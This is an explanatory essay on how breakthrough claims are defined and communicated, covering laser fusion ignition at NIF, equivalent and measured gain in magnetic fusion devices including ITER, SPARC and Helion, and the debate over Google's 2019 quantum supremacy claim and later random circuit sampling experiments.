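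In a 2026 review of the whole effort, the physicist John Lindl and his colleagues attribute the progress since 2011 to better capsules, more laser energy, more efficient hohlraums, and a better understanding of what was spoiling the implosions, helped by sharper diagnostics and detailed three-dimensional simulations (AIP, *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments*, 2026). Most of these improvements were gradual, and for a decade the public could see almost no sign of them in the headline milestone. The record gain of just over 4 is still below the 6 that Livermore predicted in a 1997 graph, even though the record experiment used a somewhat stronger laser pulse than the prediction assumed.

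### What ignition is for

The result was more immediately useful to the weapons programme. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, and has since relied on computer models, checked against laboratory experiments, to judge whether its ageing warheads would still work. Scientists can expose materials and components to the intense burst of neutrons and X-rays from an igniting capsule, and first did so during the December 2022 shot. Since then, according to Brunton, Livermore has used an ignition shot to help certify that the W87-1 warhead can survive hostile conditions. Los Alamos National Laboratory has built a modified target with a window that lets the X-rays out, so its scientists can study how radiation flows through test materials.

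Yield is what counts for this work, and more is better. A target gain of 1 has no special importance, and Hurricane told Cartlidge that there was "no magic number". NNSA's reviewers wrote in 2016 that the programme should ultimately aim for a 500 MJ source, nearly 60 times the present record.

Specialists disagreed from the start about whether NIF's results carry over to real weapons, as the 1997 committee noted. Bodner argued in 2016 that the temperatures, pressures and densities in NIF's targets are so different from those in a weapon that extrapolating would be "outrageously irresponsible". David Crandall, a former NNSA scientist who helped to oversee NIF, replied that even the failures had been useful, because weapons scientists became more careful about extrapolating from old test data after the codes wrongly predicted ignition. He added that NIF experiments had already yielded new information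 about plutonium under high pressure. These are benefits to the weapons programme, but they do not establish how closely the physics in NIF's targets matches that in a weapon. Marvin Adams, who headed NNSA's weapons programme in 2022, also claimed, though no experiment can check this, that ignition helps to deter rivals by showing that American methods are credible.

For energy, the result showed that a laser can ignite a capsule in a laboratory and release more energy than the laser light delivered. Before December 2022, that was a prediction many people doubted. It is the first requirement for a laser fusion plant, and most of the others have yet to be met. Thomas reported that Livermore's director, Kim Budil, put a power plant "probably decades" away. NIF uses laser technology from the 1980s, and Budil described igniting capsules "more than one time a day" as a goal. Campbell estimated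 that a commercial plant would need a gain of 50 to 100, and thought it would probably have to aim the laser directly at the capsule, without a hohlraum.

Hurricane listed further obstacles. By late 2023 NIF had burned at most about 5 per cent of the fuel in a capsule, while designs for power plants usually assume about 33 per cent. Some measures that made implosions more symmetrical, such as a large hohlraum around a small capsule, are the opposite of what a plant would need. He also pointed out that an average American household uses 30 kilowatt-hours (108 MJ) of electricity a day. The whole fusion output of the December 2022 shot, if converted to electricity without loss, would have run that household for about 40 minutes.

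American budgets reflected the same priorities. At the time of the December shot, NNSA was spending $580 million a year on inertial fusion for the weapons stockpile. The Department of Energy had requested $3 million for inertial fusion as an energy source.

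## Breakeven claims in magnetic fusion

In January 1958, British scientists announced that ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at Harwell and then the world's largest fusion experiment, had probably achieved thermonuclear fusion, in which nuclei merge because the fuel as a whole is hot. Their evidence was the many neutrons coming from a deuterium plasma that they believed had reached five million degrees. ITER's *Sixty years ago* (2018) recounts how John Cockcroft, who headed British nuclear research, told 400 reporters that the number of neutrons was about right for thermonuclear reactions, but that nobody had proved where they came from. Under questioning he said he was "90 percent certain", and the next morning's Daily Sketch announced "A Sun of our own!" The American physicist Lyman Spitzer had already noticed that the results contradicted theory. Better measurements showed that the plasma was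 much cooler than the team had thought. Instabilities had driven some nuclei together at high speed, producing neutrons without heating the rest of the fuel. Within four months the laboratory had to correct its claim.

### Equivalent gain

The ZETA team counted real neutrons but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Later breakeven claims in magnetic fusion have more often been correct but easy to misread. In 1998 the team running JT-60U, a large Japanese tokamak, reported a gain of 1.25. QST's announcement, *JT-60U Reaches 1.25 of Equivalent Fusion Power Gain* (1998), explains that the gain was "equivalent" because the physicists had measured a plasma of deuterium and calculated what it would have produced if half the deuterium had been tritium. No magnetic device had reached scientific breakeven by late August 2026, when NIF was still the only machine of any kind to have done so.

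Many experiments avoid tritium, which is radioactive and scarce, because physicists can study most questions about confinement without it. The cost is that deuterium alone produces very little fusion power. Ishida, in *JT-60U High Performance Regimes*, gives a real gain of 0.0056 for the record shot, which works out at a little under 40 kilowatts. The equivalent gain is roughly

fusion power expected from a half-tritium fuel ÷ (heating absorbed − growth of stored heat)

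The plasma absorbed 11.77 MW of heating, of which 5.18 MW went into raising its heat content. The gain calculation divides fusion power by the remaining 6.59 MW, so a gain of 1.25 corresponds to about 8 MW of hypothetical fusion power.

The change of fuel multiplied the real gain by about 220. A deuterium-tritium reaction releases 17.6 MeV, nearly 5 times the 3.65 MeV of an average deuterium-deuterium reaction, and the mixed fuel would fuse about 46 times as often. The physicists had to assume that a plasma containing tritium would have had the same density, temperature and heat losses. They also assumed that the heating beams would still have been deuterium.

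Without the subtraction in the formula, dividing the same 8 MW by all the heating the plasma absorbed gives a gain of only about 0.7, instead of 1.25. The subtraction is reasonable because a plasma at a steady temperature needs no extra power to warm it up, and its heaters only have to replace the energy that leaks out. The result estimates the gain of a steady plasma in the same condition, but JT-60U could not hold that condition. QST's *Quasi Steady Sustainment of High Performance Reversed Shear Plasma* (1999) reports that the gain of 1.25 lasted about a hundredth of a second, while the plasma's energy confinement time was about one second.

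The record was brief because the method used to reach it also made the plasma prone to instability. The team shaped the current in the plasma to create a thin internal layer that heat crosses only slowly, which kept the core very hot but made the pressure fall steeply across the layer. As the twist of the magnetic field changed during the shot, the steep pressure drop set off an instability that grew in about ten millionths of a second and destroyed the confinement. Fujita, Kamada and colleagues report in *High Performance Experiments in JT-60U Reversed Shear Discharges* that the best results came just before this collapse. To get that far, they adjusted the heating beams according to the neutron count, which steered the plasma past an earlier danger point.

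The record was still a considerable achievement. It was not an isolated result, since fifteen shots in the campaign had an equivalent gain of about 1 or more. A new exhaust system had reduced the impurities in the plasma, and the team beat its 1996 result of 1.05 with a lower plasma current. Ishida also reports that, by the team's calculation, 82 per cent of the fusion reactions were thermonuclear, a point on which the ZETA scientists had been mistaken about their own experiment. By 1999 the team could hold an equivalent gain of about 0.5 for 0.8 seconds, which is less impressive than the record but closer to what a power plant needs.

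JET, the European tokamak in Britain, provides the nearest thing to a test of such calculations, because its team used both methods.

| Machine and year | Fuel | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| JET, published 1992 | deuterium | 1.14 | calculated equivalent |
| JT-60U, 1996 | deuterium | 1.05 | calculated equivalent |
| JET, 1997 | deuterium-tritium | about 0.67 | measured |
| JT-60U, 1998 | deuterium | 1.25 | calculated equivalent |
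| JT-60U, reported 1999 | deuterium | about 0.5 | calculated equivalent |
| JET, 2021 | deuterium-tritium | 0.33 | measured |
| JET, 2023 | deuterium-tritium | 0.37 | measured |

The 1992 calculation could still be right, even though the figure dropped from 1.14 to about two-thirds. The two figures come from different shots, and the measured one makes no allowance for heat that went into warming the plasma. Without that allowance, JT-60U's record would also be about 0.7. The two machines probably performed about equally well at their best, though their best-known figures fall on opposite sides of breakeven. When Wurzel and Hsu added a chart of scientific gain to their survey in 2025, they counted only fusion power that a machine had actually produced. By that rule, JET's 1997 shot is the tokamak record, and JT-60U does not appear on the chart.

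### JET's energy records

Before it closed, JET set two more world records for the fusion energy produced in one shot, both with tritium fuel: 59 MJ in 2021 and 69 MJ in 2023. Neither shot came close to JET's own record for gain. A shot's energy is its power multiplied by its duration, so a long shot can release a great deal of energy while the heaters supply far more. The gains were 0.33 and 0.37, which implies that the heaters delivered roughly 180 MJ each time.

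JET's scientists wanted the campaigns to show that they could run long pulses and to help develop ways of operating ITER. For those purposes, a steady plasma at a modest gain is more useful than a brief peak, and Wurzel and Hsu note that the campaigns were not meant to set gain records. But "record fusion energy" sounds like a step towards breakeven, and comparing it with laser results adds to the confusion. JET's 69 MJ is eight times the highest yield at NIF, but JET's gain was less than a tenth of NIF's record.

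Another tokamak, TFTR at Princeton, holds a triple product record and reached ion temperatures above 40 keV in 1996. A year later, JET achieved a higher gain than TFTR but a lower triple product.

### ITER's tenfold gain

ITER is designed to produce 500 MW of fusion power in a plasma that receives 50 MW from its heaters, a scientific gain of 10. Alpha particles carry a fifth of the fusion power, so they would heat the fuel with 100 MW, twice as much as the heaters. Physicists could then study a new kind of plasma, one that mostly heats itself, and test whether they can control it. At breakeven, a gain of 1, alpha particles would supply only a sixth of the heating, so reaching it in a tokamak marks no sudden change in how the plasma behaves.

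The 50 MW covers only the heat that reaches the plasma. It excludes the power lost in the heating equipment and the electricity for refrigerators, pumps and everything else on the site. People speaking for ITER often left this out. The project's website once described a machine designed to produce "500 MW of output power for 50 MW of input power", as the science journalist Steven Krivit (2019) pointed out in a letter to the European commissioner Miguel Arias Cañete. Krivit's news site, New Energy Times, lists such statements in *Public Communications by Fusion Representatives*. In one from 2012, ITER's deputy director-general Carlos Alejaldre told a Swiss audience that the machine would generate ten times more energy than it received.

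Krivit was checking figures for a book when he looked into the tenfold gain, according to WHYY's *A fusion experiment promised to be the next step*. He published his findings in *The ITER Power Amplification Myth* (2017). In a summary, *New Report Published* (2017), he wrote that ITER would produce only 1.6 times as much heat as it used in electricity. That implies the site would draw about 300 MW, six times the 50 MW in the public statements, while the plasma is producing 500 MW. Krivit began his career covering low-energy nuclear reactions, a field that grew out of discredited cold fusion claims, which might make some fusion scientists distrust him. But he named three established physicists who he said had confirmed the power values: Daniel Jassby, formerly of Princeton, Hartmut Zohm of the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, and Steven Cowley, then head of the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

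Even the ratio of 1.6 overstates how ITER would perform as a power plant, because it compares heat with electricity. If a plant of ITER's design captured the 500 MW of fusion power and the 50 MW of heating, and turned 40 per cent of the total into electricity, it would generate 220 MW and use 300 MW, a shortfall of 80 MW. *ITER's net loss*, Krivit's letter to Physics Today, gives the same figure as the best case. The same plasma thus has a scientific gain of 10 and an engineering gain of about −0.27.

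ITER's defenders can fairly reply that it was not designed as a power plant. It has no turbines, and an experiment that answers a question about plasma need not generate the electricity it uses. Krivit (2018) himself found that ITER's formal objective was accurate and used terms such as "fusion power" and "auxiliary power" precisely. He traced the errors to what scientists and officials later told the public, journalists and governments.

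That finding weakens Krivit's further charge that the project engaged in a long deception. People who routinely use "input power" to mean heating power may forget that others will take it to mean electricity. Krivit's *ITER True and False* (2018) even classes "500 MW of fusion power" as misleading, though a physicist would consider it exact. But he was right on the main point, that some public statements were false in ordinary English. They came from people who knew the difference, and governments paying for ITER heard them.

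ITER has since changed its wording, and its website now states that the machine "will not produce electricity" and describes 500 MW of "fusion power" from 50 MW "injected in the systems that heat the plasma". This is much better but still slightly wrong, because the 50 MW is what the heating systems deliver to the plasma, and they need more than that to run. At 70 per cent efficiency, a typical figure for magnetic fusion, they would draw about 71 MW. A description that fully met Krivit's objection would give the site's electricity demand next to the gain.

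### Commonwealth Fusion Systems and SPARC

Private companies also use different definitions of breakeven. Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) uses scientific gain. In a post on the company's blog, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) equates "net fusion energy" with a gain above 1 in SPARC, the tokamak CFS is building in Massachusetts. He describes this as more energy from fusion "than needed to sustain it", which is open to the same misreading as ITER's old wording. At typical efficiencies, a magnetic device with a gain of exactly 1 could regenerate only 56 per cent of the electricity it used. CFS does give the gain alongside the phrase, and it plans to generate electricity with a later machine, ARC.

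CFS has also set a cautious target. Phil Snyder, who leads plasma physics at CFS, says the company designed SPARC to exceed a gain of 10. SPARC could therefore fall short of its design by a factor of ten and still achieve net fusion energy as CFS defines it. This margin makes the promise more credible but the milestone less informative. A magnetic power plant probably needs a gain of about 20, so a result of 1.1 would cast doubt on the models CFS is using to design ARC, even though it would be the first measured breakeven in a magnetic device.

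To reach breakeven, CFS plans to begin with a simple first plasma and work up to stronger pulses. One option is to run the magnets at their full 12.2 tesla with the plasma in its ordinary state, known as L-mode. Another is to use a weaker field and put the plasma into H-mode, where the edge holds heat better and the pressure is higher. Having two routes matters because tokamaks do not always behave as expected.

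The largest early doubt about SPARC concerned its high-temperature superconducting magnets. CFS tested its first large-scale prototype in 2021, which Shankland says led to a $1.8 billion funding round. By August 2026, CFS had tested 13 of the production magnets, and they performed almost identically. A magnet test is a useful milestone because it addresses a specific risk and its result is hard to dispute, though it cannot show how the plasma will behave.

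Investors put another $1 billion into Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) in July 2026 (Proctor, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*, 2026). World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) described it as the largest single round for any fusion company since one in 2021. At the end of August, CFS expected to start operating SPARC "in coming months", so its claim about net energy was still a forecast.

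### General Fusion and another "equivalent"

The Canadian company General Fusion aims to reach "scientific breakeven equivalent", where "equivalent" has the same meaning as it had at JT-60U. Its current machine, Lawson Machine 26, compresses deuterium, and the goal is to reach conditions in which deuterium-tritium fuel would break even. Success would be a major result, but the machine would have released less fusion energy than it took to heat the plasma.

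The company's method is to form a magnetised plasma inside a metal shell and then crush the shell around it. Compression heats the plasma if it happens faster than the heat escapes. Earlier tests, which used explosives to drive the shell inward, show how hard this is. In the best one, according to Wurzel and Hsu, the density rose nearly 200-fold, but the ions warmed only from 600 to 629 electronvolts and the electrons did not warm at all. The compression took 139 microseconds, while the electrons lost their heat in about 50.

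In General Fusion's earlier tests, the triple product just before the plasma lost stability was about 20,000 times lower than in JT-60U's record shot, based on values from Wurzel and Hsu. Those tests came before the company's current machine, Lawson Machine 26, so they indicate the size of the problem but not the company's present performance. Wurzel and Hsu's August 2025 update, which covers peer-reviewed results, added two of General Fusion's earlier experiments but nothing from Lawson Machine 26. The reliability of an equivalent gain depends on the measurements behind it, so outsiders will need the density, temperature and confinement time as well as the resulting ratio to judge a claim of breakeven.

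### Helion and net electricity

Helion Energy, based in Everett, Washington, chose the most demanding target. In each pulse of its machines, magnets squeeze a plasma until it fuses. The plasma then expands against the magnetic field and drives a current back into the coils. Helion hopes to recover most of the energy this way, without a steam turbine.

If that works, Helion needs far less fusion than its competitors. Setting the engineering gain to zero shows that a plant covers its own electricity when

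scientific gain = 1 ÷ (*e* × *h*) − 1

where *h* is the efficiency of the heating and *e* that of generating electricity. If the product of the two is 0.28, as in a typical magnetic device with a turbine, the plant needs a gain of 2.6. At 0.5 it needs a gain of 1, and at 0.85 less than 0.2. Helion could in principle sell electricity without ever reaching scientific breakeven, or pass breakeven and still lose power if its recovery system disappointed. Net electricity is the right test for such a design because it covers the fusion and the recovery together.

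In 2026 Helion stopped using net electricity as the test for its prototype, Polaris, which it had once expected to pass as soon as 2024. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reported that the goal had become "demonstrating electricity from fusion". Helion said on its website that net electricity was "not well defined" in the industry and caused confusion. The term can be ambiguous, since a pulsed machine might return more electricity to its capacitors than a pulse took out while the site as a whole still drew power from the grid. Helion could have solved the problem by stating whether it meant net output at the capacitors or for the whole site. The new goal has no threshold, so Polaris would meet it by converting any amount of fusion energy into electricity.

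The change came as two plasma physicists questioned whether the design can work. Timothée Nicolas concluded that a reactor like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to offset its losses, and told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude". He also described himself as a pessimist about getting electricity from any company's reactor. Karl Lackner challenged Helion's assumption that the ions can stay much hotter than the electrons. Fusion depends on the temperature of the ions, so heat they pass to the electrons doesn't contribute to fusion. Lackner found that the temperature difference would probably not last in a power plant.

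Helion replied that its pulses can produce fusion and recover the energy before the ions cool, and that its recovery system is much more efficient than past estimates suggest. Both sides are arguing about quantities that Helion could measure on Polaris. But Helion publishes less of its research than competitors such as CFS, and a published net electricity result that clearly stated which energy inputs and outputs it counted would have answered much of the criticism.

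The company has also softened its promises for Orion, the power plant it is building in Malaga, Washington, to supply Microsoft. In 2025 Helion said it was on track to supply electricity in 2028. Its website now gives 2028 as the date for "initial operations", which it does not define. Jackie Siebens, Helion's public affairs director, told a conference in the summer of 2026 that the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 MW in 2028, and full power will not come before 2029 or 2030. She said the Microsoft contract requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. Neuhauser could not establish whether that includes delivering any electricity, and both companies declined to comment. A week after his report, Helion added $35 million to the funding round it had announced in June, bringing it to $500 million (Stiffler 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*).

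## Google's 2019 claim of quantum supremacy

In October 2019 Google announced that Sycamore, its quantum processor, had completed in 200 seconds a calculation that would take the world's fastest supercomputer 10,000 years. The company called this "quantum supremacy". IBM, which also builds quantum computers, replied that a supercomputer could do the calculation in two and a half days. In 2021 three physicists in China performed the calculation in 15 hours on a cluster of graphics processors. Several teams have since run larger versions of the experiment that nobody has reproduced on a classical computer, but many physicists still doubt that any quantum computer has outperformed classical ones.

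### A milestone on a useless task

The physicist John Preskill coined the term "quantum supremacy" in 2012 to mean performing tasks with controlled quantum systems "going beyond what can be achieved with ordinary digital computers" (quoted in Hangleiter, 2026, *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*). The definition does not require the task to be useful. No quantum computer of the 2010s could factor numbers or simulate molecules large enough to be difficult for a classical computer, but one might manage an artificial task much sooner. Hangleiter writes that success would show that quantum computing was more than the idea of a few academics who took quantum mechanics too seriously.

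Google had practical reasons as well. In *Quantum Supremacy Using a Programmable Superconducting Processor* (2019), the post announcing the result, two of the project's leaders, Martinis and Boixo, wrote that people had been asking for 30 years whether quantum computers would ever do anything useful and were worth the investment. They thought such a large undertaking needed "decisive short-term goals", and chose a test that a machine fails if any one of its components is not good enough. *A blueprint for demonstrating quantum supremacy with superconducting qubits* (2017), based on work with nine qubits, had predicted that success would "prove" that engineered quantum systems can outperform the most advanced classical computers.

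*Supplementary information for "Quantum supremacy using a programmable superconducting processor"* (2019) says that a demonstration of quantum supremacy needs a mathematically specified task and a programmable device. The gap between quantum and classical running times must also widen as the problem grows, until the task becomes impractical for a supercomputer running any known classical algorithm. Google's team acknowledged that the classical baseline is "a moving target", but expected the problem size at which this happens to shift only a little, because each small increase in size multiplies the computation a classical computer must do.

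### Random circuit sampling

In Google's task, random circuit sampling, a computer program first generates a random circuit. In each cycle of the circuit, every qubit receives one of three single-qubit gates, chosen at random but never the same one twice in a row. Neighbouring qubits then interact in pairs through two-qubit gates, in a fixed order that the team designed to make classical simulation hard. After 20 cycles, the machine measures all 53 qubits, which gives a string of 53 zeros and ones. The machine runs the same circuit about a million times.

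Some strings are more likely than others because the many paths through the circuit interfere, much as laser light forms bright and dark speckles on a wall. The task is to produce strings with the probabilities an error-free circuit would give them. Nobody can check this by counting how often each string appears, because there are 2⁵³ possible strings, about 9 quadrillion, and a sample of a million will almost never contain the same one twice.

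The cross-entropy benchmark (XEB) avoids the counting. For a circuit of n qubits, the score is

XEB = 2ⁿ × (average of p(x)) − 1

where p(x) is the probability that the error-free circuit gives to string x, and the average runs over the strings that the machine produced. A classical computer has to calculate each p(x). If the strings are uniformly random, the average of p(x) is 1/2ⁿ and the score is 0.

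A perfect machine scores 1 because it produces more likely strings more often. Let y be a string's probability multiplied by 2ⁿ, so that y = 1 for an average string. In a sufficiently random circuit, the share of strings at each value of y falls off as e⁻ʸ. A perfect machine produces each string with probability proportional to y, so the average y among its samples is the integral of y²e⁻ʸ from zero to infinity, which is 2. The score is this average minus 1, which gives 1.

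If a machine runs perfectly with probability F and otherwise returns a random string, its score is F × 1 + (1 − F) × 0 = F. Under these conditions, the XEB estimates the machine's fidelity and requires far fewer samples than fully reconstructing the quantum state.

### Sycamore's score

Sycamore had 54 qubits, one of which did not work. On 53-qubit circuits with 20 cycles, its estimated score was 0.00224, with an uncertainty of 0.00021. Detecting such a small score requires many samples, because the statistical error is about one divided by the square root of the number of samples. A million samples would give an error of 0.001, so the team collected 30 million from ten circuits.

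A fidelity of 0.224 per cent means that roughly one run in 450 was free of errors. The error rates of the individual parts predict a similar fidelity. The gate counts in the table come from *Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2020), a review of the field, and the average error rates come from Google's supplement. The team measured those rates with all the qubits operating at once.

| Operation | Number in one run | Average error | Chance that none fails |
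|---|---|---|---|
| Single-qubit gates | 1,113 | 0.16% | 17% |
| Two-qubit gates | 430 | 0.62% | 6.9% |
| Readout of a qubit | 53 | 3.77% | 13% |
| Whole run | | | 0.15% |

The last row is the product of the three above it. Using median error rates instead of averages gives 0.24 per cent, so the measured score lies between the two estimates. The team also tested readout on its own by preparing 150 known strings and reading them back. All 53 bits were correct in 13.6 per cent of trials, close to the table's figure.

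This agreement was an important result. The multiplication is valid only if errors occur independently, which was not obvious for a highly entangled state of 53 qubits. The standard theory of quantum error correction also assumes independent errors. Some sceptics had warned that quantum information might prove too fragile at this scale. Martinis and Boixo wrote that earlier experiments had tested quantum mechanics in state spaces of about 1,000 dimensions, while theirs had 10 quadrillion, and everything still worked as expected. The later simulations did not weaken this result, because it does not depend on the speed of classical computers.

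### Ten thousand years or two and a half days

Google could not run the classical simulation, so it estimated how long it would take. A direct simulation has to store 2⁵³ complex numbers, which would fill 18 petabytes even at two bytes per number, the most compact encoding the team considered. The largest supercomputers had less than 3 petabytes of working memory, so the team based its estimate on a method that needs less memory but more time. This method cuts the chip into two halves, simulates each half separately, and adds up all the ways the gates across the cut could have linked them.

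Sycamore's circuit had 35 such gates, which gives about 7 × 10¹⁹ combinations. Matching a fidelity of 0.2 per cent requires only 0.2 per cent of them. The team timed a tiny sample of the work and extrapolated to about 10,000 years on a million processor cores. At Google's cloud prices, the job would have cost $3.1 trillion. By the same method, a circuit of 12 cycles would take two hours and one of 16 cycles four years. The team also mentioned a shortcut it had not implemented, which might by itself make the simulation 16 times faster and cut the 10,000 years to about 600.

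IBM's *On "quantum supremacy"* objected that Google had overlooked disk storage. The accompanying technical paper, *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits* (Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues, 2019), planned a simulation on Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Summit would store the whole list of numbers on disk in 65,536 files. It would load 256 at a time into memory, apply as many gates as possible to that slice, write it back and go on to the next. The plan minimised these slow disk operations. IBM estimated that 20 cycles would take two and a half days and produce the complete, error-free output instead of samples with a fidelity of 0.2 per cent.

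The running time of IBM's method grows linearly with the number of cycles but exponentially with the number of qubits. Simulating a somewhat larger chip would have required more disk space than any existing system had.

IBM's figure, like Google's, was an estimate, and both remained untested for two years. Pednault and colleagues stated that they had not run the computation and had estimated the time from published performance figures and internal benchmarks. The run would have needed nearly all of Summit's memory and disks at once. Pan, Chen and Zhang, the physicists who later simulated the experiment by another method, called IBM's plan "apparently unrealistic".

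Even if IBM was right, Sycamore was about a thousand times faster than Summit. *Superconducting Qubits* (2019), a review article, put Sycamore's speed advantage at three to nine orders of magnitude, depending on the classical method and hardware, and called the result a watershed either way. But Google's condition was that the task be impractical for a supercomputer, and a job that takes two and a half days is practical, so on IBM's figures the claim failed Google's test as well as Preskill's.

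IBM was a competitor with its own 53-qubit processor, which may explain its eagerness to reply but doesn't affect whether its calculation was correct. The company also objected to the word "supremacy" because it adds to the hype around the field and recalls white supremacy, two objections that Preskill himself had summarised. It added that headlines announcing supremacy would mislead the public, because quantum computers will work alongside classical ones and never replace them. Many researchers now say "quantum advantage" instead.

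### The classical simulation

Google's figure of 10,000 years assumed one particular algorithm. In *Simulating the Sycamore quantum supremacy circuits*, Pan and Zhang (2021), physicists at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, used a better one to produce a million strings from the hardest Sycamore circuit in five days on 60 graphics processors. The strings scored 0.739, over 300 times Sycamore's score. But they were correlated, and producing correlated strings is a different and easier task than producing independent ones, as Sycamore did.

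Later that year the two physicists and a colleague removed this difference. In *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits*, Pan, Chen and Zhang (2021) treated the circuit as a tensor network, a web of small tables of numbers joined by links. Multiplying out the whole web gives the circuit's output but takes an enormous amount of computation. They cut eight links, which removed four of the 430 two-qubit gates and made the web much easier to multiply out. Each cut halves the fidelity, so eight cuts reduce it to 1/256, or 0.0039, and some smaller approximations brought it to 0.0037. This is far below the fidelity of 1 for an exact simulation, but higher than Sycamore's 0.002.

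The calculation took about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors and gave about a million independent samples. The three physicists published the samples and the code. They estimated that an efficient version on the largest modern supercomputers would take a few dozen seconds, less than the 200 seconds Sycamore took. According to Hangleiter, classical computers can now match Sycamore's samples within minutes.

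If IBM's plan was as unrealistic as Pan and colleagues thought, Google's claim was true when the company made it but stopped being true two years later. Google's team was also right that the limit of classical simulation would move only a little, as measured by circuit size. Google's estimates implied that 15 hours was enough to simulate a circuit with 12 to 14 cycles, so better algorithms and different hardware extended the limit by about seven cycles. But the public had heard "10,000 years", and an error by a factor of several million looked like a refutation. Google could have avoided much of the damage by giving a range, or by describing the figure as the time required by the best method it knew.

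### A proxy of a proxy

Even the score of 0.00224 was partly an inference. Calculating an XEB score requires the exact probability of every sampled string, and a quantum machine's low fidelity does not reduce the computation needed. Google estimated that the exact calculation for its hardest circuits would have taken about five million years, roughly 500 times as long as imitating the samples. A large enough classical computer could therefore fake the results of any experiment of this kind with less computation than it would need to check them.

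Google's team estimated performance on the hard circuits by running three variants that are easier to simulate. In "patch" circuits, the two halves of the chip never interact, so a classical computer can score each half separately. "Elided" circuits leave out only some of the early gates between the halves. The third variant keeps every gate but puts them in an order that is easier to simulate. Wherever the team could also score the complete circuits, the results agreed. Patch scores typically differed from full scores by 5 per cent, and elided scores were on average 1 per cent higher than full scores. The published score for 20 cycles comes from elided circuits.

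Hangleiter calls such evidence "a proxy of a proxy", because the score of a simplified circuit stands in for the score of the full circuit, which stands in for the fidelity. He trusts it because estimates based on different simplifications gave the same value, and it would be a strange coincidence if they all went wrong together exactly where nobody could check. Classical simulation later improved enough to overturn the claim of supremacy, and in 2024 other researchers used improved methods to calculate the XEB of the 2019 experiment directly. The result matched Google's estimate within the error bars.

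### Spoofing

That check confirmed the first proxy. The second, which uses the score to estimate fidelity, is less reliable because classical programs called spoofers can get a respectable XEB score without imitating the quantum state at all. A sample that is roughly correct within separate patches of the chip, but wrong about how the patches relate, still resembles the ideal output slightly, which is enough for a small positive score. A spoofer therefore adds heavy artificial noise at chosen places to break the circuit into small pieces that are easy to simulate. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the circuit, whereas the method of Pan and colleagues still takes exponential time.

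A real machine can also end up with a misleading score if it is noisy enough. With n qubits, d layers of gates and an error rate ε per qubit in each layer, fidelity falls roughly as

F ≈ e^(−εnd)

If ε is below c/n, where c is a constant that depends on the circuit's design, the XEB falls at the same rate as the fidelity and is a good estimate of it. Above that level, the XEB falls only as e^(−κd), where κ is another constant that does not depend on the number of qubits. The fidelity of a large, noisy machine then falls almost to zero while its XEB remains measurable. The change at ε = c/n is abrupt, and physicists describe it as a phase transition.

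Google did not know about this threshold in 2019, and Hangleiter places that year's experiment right at it. The best reason to trust Sycamore's fidelity is therefore that multiplying the error rates gives nearly the same answer without using the full circuit's score. In its larger 2024 experiment, Google checked that the machine was well below the threshold.

### The larger experiments

The table follows the series as Hangleiter reports it. USTC is the University of Science and Technology of China. Its processors, like Google's, use superconducting circuits. Quantinuum is a company that uses trapped ions as qubits.

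| Experiment | Qubits | Two-qubit gate error | Readout error | Simulated classically? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 | 53 | 0.6% | 4% | yes, in 2021 |
| USTC, 2021 | 56 | similar | similar | no, but probably within reach |
| Google, 2024 | 70 | 0.4% | 1% | no |
| USTC, 2025 | 83 | 0.4% | 1% | no |
| Quantinuum, 2025 | 56 | 0.15% | 0.15% | no |
| Quantinuum, 2026 | 98 | lower | lower | no |

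The USTC team estimated in *Strong quantum computational advantage using a superconducting quantum processor* (2021) that simulating its task classically would take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as simulating Sycamore's. That year, other researchers calculated that thousands of graphics processors might do it in a few days. Later experiments have a much larger margin over classical computers. Quantinuum's machines also have fidelities of around 10 per cent, against about 0.1 per cent for the superconducting ones, so a simulator that has to match them cannot discard nearly as much of the circuit as Pan and colleagues did.

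### Hangleiter's argument

Dominik Hangleiter, a physicist at Berkeley and ETH Zurich, thinks these experiments have settled the question, and he was surprised to find his colleagues unconvinced. In an earlier blog post, also called *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, he described polling the audiences at two of his talks, mostly physicists with a few computer scientists. Both times, fewer than half thought that quantum advantage had been achieved. The polls were informal and are weak evidence about the whole field, but the audiences were close to the subject. Hangleiter got the impression that people had dismissed Google's claim after the classical simulation and had not followed the larger experiments.

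In the September 2026 version of his paper, he sets three conditions for a demonstration. The machine must be programmed to solve a task specified in advance, its lead over classical computers must grow with the size of the problem, and no classical computer of the time can be able to solve the task. These are close to Google's 2019 conditions. He argues that neither of the last two is enough without the other, because a five-qubit machine could qualify on a growing lead alone, and a lead at one problem size could disappear when someone finds a better classical algorithm.

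Much of the argument is about what task a machine solves when it is wrong more than 99 per cent of the time. The task could be to produce strings with nearly the ideal probabilities, but testing that takes exponentially many samples. It could be to reach a certain XEB score, but spoofers might do that too. Hangleiter prefers to ask for samples from a quantum state of at least a given fidelity, and to let the person setting the task choose how to measure the state after the machine has committed to it. Without this commitment the task would be trivial. For any random circuit there is a state that has a fidelity of about 79 per cent but gives uniformly random strings under the standard measurement, so someone could flip coins and claim to be sampling from it.

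No known classical algorithm performs this version of the task efficiently, even at fidelities far below 1 per cent. Spoofing algorithms fail it because the states they imitate have almost no fidelity. According to Hangleiter, the experiments pass because their noise was below the threshold under which the XEB reliably indicates fidelity.

Hangleiter admits that he redefined the task after the fact. The task in Google's 2019 paper was to produce samples with a high enough XEB, and the paper did not mention a choice of measurement. Scientists at the National Ignition Facility had done something similar when they replaced target gain with the Lawson criterion after a shot that met only the latter. Hangleiter's redefinition is less suspicious, because it makes the task harder for the quantum computer as well as for its classical rivals. But most of the experiments measured each circuit in only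 one way, so to say that they solved his task is to assume that they would have done equally well with another measurement. This is reasonable, since changing the measurement takes only single-qubit gates, which are much more accurate than two-qubit gates. A 2025 experiment did choose the measurement after preparing the state.

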